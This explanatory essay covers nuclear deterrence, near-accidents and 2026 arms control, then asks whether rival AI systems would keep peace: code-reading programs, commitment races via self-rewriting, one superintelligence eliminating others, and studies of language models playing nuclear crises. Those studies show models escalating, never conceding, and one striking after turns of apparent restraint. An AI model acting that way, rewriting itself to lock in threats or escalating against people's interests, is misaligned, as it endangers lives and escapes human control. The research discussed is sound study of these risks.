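Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly, though never on a large scale. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a disputed river island, and further clashes followed. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The two prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began the next month. China's arsenal was small and vulnerable, so fear of certain nuclear retaliation can't fully explain why the Soviet Union held back.

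In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied mountain posts on India's side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them back with infantry, artillery and air strikes but ordered its pilots not to cross the line. The fighting had probably killed more than a thousand people by the time Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

India and Pakistan fought again for four days in May 2025. According to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, India attacked air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, but both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

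All three cases fit Waltz's expectation that nuclear states will fight only for small stakes and then draw back. But India showed less restraint in its choice of targets in 2025 than in 1999. The political scientist Glenn Snyder warned in 1965 that confidence in nuclear deterrence could make smaller attacks seem safer. If each side keeps learning that it can go a little further, its past restraint is a poor guide to how it will act in the next crisis.

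Accidents are a separate danger. These are some of the best-known cases:

| Year | What happened | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine off Cuba. By some accounts, its captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. | Another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, reportedly calmed him. |
| 1979 | A training program made American warning screens show a huge Soviet attack. | Radars and satellites showed no missiles. |
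| 1980 | A faulty computer chip produced false American warnings. | The numbers on the screens made no sense. |
| 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. |
| 1995 | Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. | The rocket was not heading for Russia. |
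| 2022 | India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. | Pakistan did not retaliate. |

Six incidents in about sixty years is roughly one a decade. If each had a one-in-ten chance of causing a nuclear war, the risk from such incidents was about 1 per cent a year, and the world had a 53 per cent chance of getting through all six. If each had a one-in-a-hundred chance, the risk was about 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance of getting through all six was 94 per cent. The world's survival fits both rates, but over a century the first gives a 63 per cent chance of war and the second a 10 per cent chance. This evidence is therefore compatible with both Sagan's worry about organisations and Waltz's faith in caution.

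### Arms limits in late 2026

No treaty has limited the largest arsenals since February 2026, when New START, the last such agreement between the United States and Russia, expired. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles, and provided for inspections (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August.

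Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* reports that President Putin offered to keep the treaty's numerical limits for a time. The United States wasn't interested, because it didn't want to restrain itself while China was building more weapons. Some Cold War agreements remain in force, but they are meant to prevent misunderstandings and don't limit weapons.

SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, though Russia and the United States still hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in the year to January 2026.

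On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated the 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limits. The next day a Russian deputy foreign minister said there were no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

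China's reluctance illustrates Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* argues that a country with a smaller arsenal and a promise not to use it first depends on concealment. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with China and the United States, but those two have none with each other. The three could later agree to keep to New START's limit of 700 deployed delivery vehicles. China is unlikely to exceed that limit anyway, but the agreement might be unstable without formal verification.

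The superpowers had no treaty limiting their strategic missiles until 1972, and they survived the Cuban missile crisis without one, so the loss of treaty limits doesn't mean that war is close. But the United States, Russia and China must each now plan against two rivals, and each has less reliable information about what the other two will build.

### Why the great powers have not fought

Deterrence best explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war, even though they traded little, distrusted each other deeply and had no stronger country to restrain them. The political scientist John Mueller thought nuclear weapons mattered much less. He argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that people in developed countries had come to see major war as obsolete, much as earlier generations had come to see duelling. His argument could help explain why France and Germany no longer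 prepare to fight each other, but it is less convincing for the two superpowers, which kept thousands of missiles ready to launch.

American dominance may explain peace among America's allies, and perhaps among the great powers in the 1990s, but not the peace between the two Cold War blocs. Trade alone is a weak explanation, since Europe's powers traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914. A norm against conquest may have protected many small states since 1945, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine shows that a great power can defy it. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, reports the sociologist Michael Mann's objection that the long peace applies mainly to Western Europe and North America.

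Luck could have played a part alongside any of these. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Deterrence could have made deliberate war very unlikely while leaving a real risk of accidental war, and deterrence and luck together fit the record better than either alone. A, B and C would have the same deterrence, but they couldn't count on luck to keep them out of an accidental war.

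### From many states to few

Over thousands of years, the world's political units have mostly merged. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in 1978 that there were about 600,000 independent ones in 1000 BC, many of them single villages. There are now about 200 countries. In ancient China, seven major states competed for more than two centuries before Qin conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC. The six might have stopped Qin together, but it kept them apart with bribes and separate deals. The countries in Wagner's model would have seen the danger and united in time.

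Qin's conquest of its rivals was not an isolated case. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight systems of states across more than two thousand years and found no general tendency towards balance. This is evidence against the view that rivalry alone will keep several powers independent indefinitely.

But most of this merging happened when a conqueror could seize land and people without risking its own destruction. Since 1945 the number of countries has risen as empires broke up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that states have very rarely disappeared through violence since the Second World War. Europe also resisted conquest by a single power for centuries, despite the efforts of Napoleon and Hitler.

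A count of all countries can miss changes among the strongest, because a power can lose its top rank without being eliminated. There were eight great powers in 1914, and only the United States, China and Russia now have very large nuclear arsenals or are quickly building one. Most of the other 1914 powers lost their rank through defeat, exhaustion or slower growth, but all except Austria-Hungary survived in some form.

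## Whether AI systems would keep the peace with one another

Every state in that record had to guess what its rivals intended. If A, B and C were advanced AI systems instead of countries, each controlling weapons that could destroy the others, they might not have to guess, because each could let the others read a copy of its code.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each party submits a program that can read the other's code before acting. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a program equilibrium if neither party could gain by submitting a different one. The simplest peaceful example is a program that holds back if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise attacks.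 If both parties submit it, each gets 3 points. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most 1.

Grim trigger punishes an attack in later rounds, so it doesn't help a party that is destroyed in the first round. A's program doesn't need later rounds, because it holds back only if B's program will too. This works only if mutual attack is bad for B. If B could safely destroy A even while A was attacking, B would have no reason to submit the peaceful program.

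Requiring identical text is very strict, since one extra space in B's program would start a war. Researchers later designed a more flexible program called FairBot, which holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it. Two FairBots will hold back against each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that FairBot holds back against its own copy. If a proof existed, FairBot would find it and hold back, which would make the statement true. FairBot's code is enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both programs find it and hold back.

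A rougher kind of program simulates the other program and copies its move. One time in ten, it holds back without running the simulation, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. Against it, a program that always attacked would average 1.4 points, while one that always held back would average 3.

With three parties, this method usually fails because the simulations never finish. Each program has to simulate two others, and each of those has to simulate two more. If each simulation has a one-in-ten chance of stopping there, the whole process finishes only about one time in nine. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have shown that programs can avoid this problem by sharing a source of random numbers.

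Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, with the same drawback as the one for repeated games. Programs that can read each other's code can keep the peace, but some may still have to pay tribute to others.

The practical obstacles are larger. Today's AI systems are huge networks of numbers, and nobody can prove much about what they will do. B would also have to show that the program it disclosed was the one controlling its missiles, and that it couldn't swap in another later.

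### What better promises would leave unsolved

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) is a series on conflict involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton builds on Fearon's two main explanations for war, private information and the inability to commit. Clifton adds that rational parties may also fail to coordinate on one of several possible settlements.

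AGIs might be much better than states at dealing with private information. If B can't reveal its strength without also revealing where its missiles are, A and B could each make a copy of itself and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what A and B needed to reach a bargain. In theory, when parties can disclose secrets on condition that the other accepts a particular agreement, an efficient peaceful equilibrium always exists. To solve the commitment problem, A and B could build a joint successor whose goal was to carry out their treaty, much like the AI enforcer that states might one day share.

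Clifton gives three reasons why AGIs might fight anyway. A system could need months to make itself readable, and a less open rival might overtake it in that time. AGIs might also become able to start a destructive war before they can redesign themselves or understand a rival's code. And some systems may be so complex that others can only learn how willing they are to fight by running simulations that take a lot of resources. The first two problems are worst early on, when several systems are developing quickly and shifts in power would be largest.

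Partial progress could even do harm. A party that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and may make more of them. Some parties may also value a rival's losses for their own sake, which would leave them with less to lose from a war. Clifton suggests that training could produce such spite by accident. If developers keep whichever system scores higher than its opponent, they reward a system for giving up 1 point to make its opponent lose 2. Tit for tat, which never outscores its partner, would do badly in such training.

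### Racing to commit first

The ability to make unbreakable commitments also creates a danger. In the game of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels before looking, they crash. An AI system could make a similar commitment by rewriting its own code. A party that thinks only about future consequences will give in to any threat it is sure its opponent will carry out, so each party gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. This commitment race pushes both sides to make their most important decisions early, when they have the least information.

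Two parties that only want a fair deal can still end up in a war this way. Suppose A and B share the output of a dam, worth 100 units a year, and A has no use for more than 50. One rule, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of their gains and gives each of them 50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same proportion of the most it could get, so A receives 33 and B receives 67. If A has committed to fight anyone who leaves it less than the 50 it gets under the first rule, and B anyone who leaves it less than the 67 it gets under the second, their demands add up to 117 and they fight.

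A party can resist unfair demands without committing itself to certain war. If A thinks B deserves 50 and B demands 67, A can accept at random, slightly less than three quarters of the time. B then averages just under 50, so it gains nothing by demanding 67 instead of 50. This works well against a bully that wants the largest possible share, but less well against a party that sincerely thinks 67 is fair and won't budge, because the two then fight about one time in four.

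Commitments can also include exceptions. A and B could each promise to hold out for a fair share unless the other has made a conflicting promise, in which case they would hold a second round of bargaining. Clifton describes a series of such fallbacks. Another proposal is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", so that it responds to a threat of something harmless as it would to a threat against its owner, and nobody suffers if the harmless threat is carried out.

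It is hard to judge how common commitment races would be. People rarely bind themselves irrevocably, and societies have developed norms of fairness and a dislike of bullies that make early threats less effective. AI systems trained on human writing may learn some of these tendencies. But a system that can rewrite itself can make commitments that a person could not, and it may do so before anyone has trained it to wait.

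### One superintelligence or several

A, B and C can bargain only if at least two of them survive. Philosophers use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one powerful system or several would remain. In a simple version, the answer depends on three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, how long its rival needs to prepare a defence, and how far the rival lags behind.

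Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5. If B starts 3 days after A, its defence is ready on day 8, and both survive. If B starts 60 days after A, A can attack before B has begun. More generally, A can eliminate B when

attack time < lag + defence time

If both systems took equally long to become dangerous, the length of that time doesn't matter. Someone who expects the lag to last months, but attack and defence to take only days, could reasonably put the chance that A can eliminate B above 90 per cent.

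The balance between attack and defence may depend on how much both sides spend. If an attacker and a defender each search the defender's computers for weaknesses and each find one, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can get in. If both search long enough, the defender finds and repairs nearly all the weaknesses.

A also has to want to attack. Suppose A values victory at 100, leaving B alone at 60 and a failed attack at 50. A then attacks if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If retaliation would lower the value of a failed attack to −100, that chance must be above 80 per cent. Uncertainty about who is ahead also favours defence, because a system that may be behind is less likely to succeed and has more need to protect itself.

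Extra rivals help for a similar reason. If A has an 80 per cent chance of disabling any one rival, independently of the rest, it has a 64 per cent chance of disabling two out of two and a 33 per cent chance of disabling five out of five. But each extra rival is also another possible attacker.

Several superintelligences may also be safer for people than one. If one in ten shared human values, a single survivor would have a one-in-ten chance of sharing them. In a large group, about a tenth would share them and could bargain for humanity. But the chance that at least one of three would is only 27 per cent, and systems built in the same way might well all turn out unfriendly. People could also die in a war between the systems, so having several is an advantage only if they mostly keep the peace.

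This reasoning covers the period in which one system might remove the others. It assumes that the systems don't bargain and that a completed defence stops every later attack, so it can't show how long the survivors would stay at peace.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

No superintelligences exist to test, but researchers can put today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into simulated crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose their actual moves from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

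| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins don't include games in which a model played itself. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then launched a campaign of nuclear strikes in the nineteenth. Its opponent, Gemini, had just cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it threatened. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

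Eight of the 30 options were concessions, starting with a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The mildest option that any model chose was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents reduced their level of force after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

Three times a model's move became all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell. In those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and tactical strikes. The rule made nuclear threats what Schelling called threats that leave something to chance. At a 10 per cent risk per turn, ten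 turns of such threats bring a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident.

The choice of model mattered as much as the situation. In a crisis over alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than hinting that they might use nuclear weapons. In the same crisis, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against major cities and ended after 16 turns.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a broader but simpler test. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crises, the models chose a nuclear option between 8 and 23 per cent of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats, and no model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers.

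The same model often gave different advice when asked the same question again. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. If A, B and C each consult a model that recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them gets that advice. But Gemini, the most consistent model in crises, also chose nuclear use most often.

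The questions on arms control let the models choose only whether or not to cooperate, and two of the models refused about 70 per cent of the time. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options, and the models did so in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which reciprocity requires but the main test had left out.

### What a game with a winner can show

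Payne's game rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Neither side could gain territory unless the other lost it, so a concession brought a side closer to losing, and the rules gave no points for a peace that benefited both sides. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who backed down. In another, the side that struck first would probably survive, while the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

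This is close to what Oye calls Deadlock, so the models' failure to ever concede is weak evidence about how AI systems would treat a treaty that all of them preferred to war. The games are stronger evidence that a model that shows restraint in one setting can lose it in another. B and C could therefore be wrong to rely on A's years of good behaviour if A comes to believe that time is running out.

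Two-player games also can't show how a third party might keep or break the peace. If A attacks B, there is no C to defend B, join the attack, or wait to fight the weakened winner. Payne lists crises with several parties as a subject for later work.

Twenty-one games are also too few to give a good estimate of the risk of rare disasters. Even if none had included all-out war, the risk could have been as high as 13 per cent per game, because at that level there is still a one-in-twenty chance of 21 games without one. Showing to the same standard that the risk was below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 games without such a war.

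### Games in which peace pays

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested a situation closer to that of A, B and C. In each round, copies of the same model chose whether to attack or do nothing. The payoffs were ordered as in the prisoner's dilemma, so every copy would score higher in a lasting peace than in a general war. Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with four models.

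| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, length unknown | 65% |
| Three players, length unknown | 81% |
| Two players, known to last ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players, length unknown, able to send messages | 42.5% |

Knowing when the game would end had the effect that theory predicts, and messages helped even though promises were not binding. War was more common with three players, which looks bad for small groups, though much of the increase could come simply from having another player who might attack. If players decide independently, a 65 per cent chance of war between two means that each attacks about 41 per cent of the time, and three such players would go to war in 79 per cent of games. This calculation is rough because some models were much more aggressive than others. Players in groups of three also showed signs of greater fear, writing more about striking before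 someone else did.

However, the game ended as soon as anyone attacked, so victims could not retaliate and bystanders could not step in. It therefore tested fear of a first strike, but not deterrence or a balance among three players. In the two-player games of unknown length, nearly all wars began in the first round, before the players had any history to learn from.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to make cooperation worthwhile. It found that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, and it cites other research in which models that reason better cooperate less. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) found the opposite tendency in five small open models. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time and several of the models more than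 80 per cent. How small models cooperate is therefore poor evidence of what more capable models would do.

Tewolde and colleagues tried repeating the game, showing players one another's past behaviour, letting them agree to contracts that moved payments between them, and providing a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will hold back for both players if both hand it their decisions, but attack on behalf of a player if only that player does so. A player then risks nothing by handing over its decision, and gains if the other does the same. Contracts and mediators worked best. Repetition produced much less cooperation when partners varied, but this is less of a problem for A, B and C because they always face the same two neighbours.

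But contracts and mediators both need outside help. Someone has to collect the payments, and the players have to trust the mediator to do what it announced. A, B and C have no one to collect payments and no mediator they can trust, unless they can build one whose code all three can check. That would bring them back to program equilibrium and its practical obstacles.

Other experiments test whether groups of models can avoid using up a shared resource. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, they managed a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) recounts that only a small fraction of models kept the resource going, mostly because the others didn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much. The paper adds a version in which one member is allowed to seize everything that is left, which is closer to living with a dominant neighbour. *Draining the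 Energy Commons* (2026) points out that models can also behave differently when the story changes but the incentives don't.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five models sharing a fishery write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. The laws could fine a member for overfishing or expel it. The models readily drafted laws to expel members, including some that would have saved the rest of the group, but almost never passed them. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, by contrast, a majority expels the others whenever it can hold together afterwards. The models' reluctance to expel members would protect a weak member like C, but the experimenters could steer it, so C would still depend on what the owners of A and B wanted.
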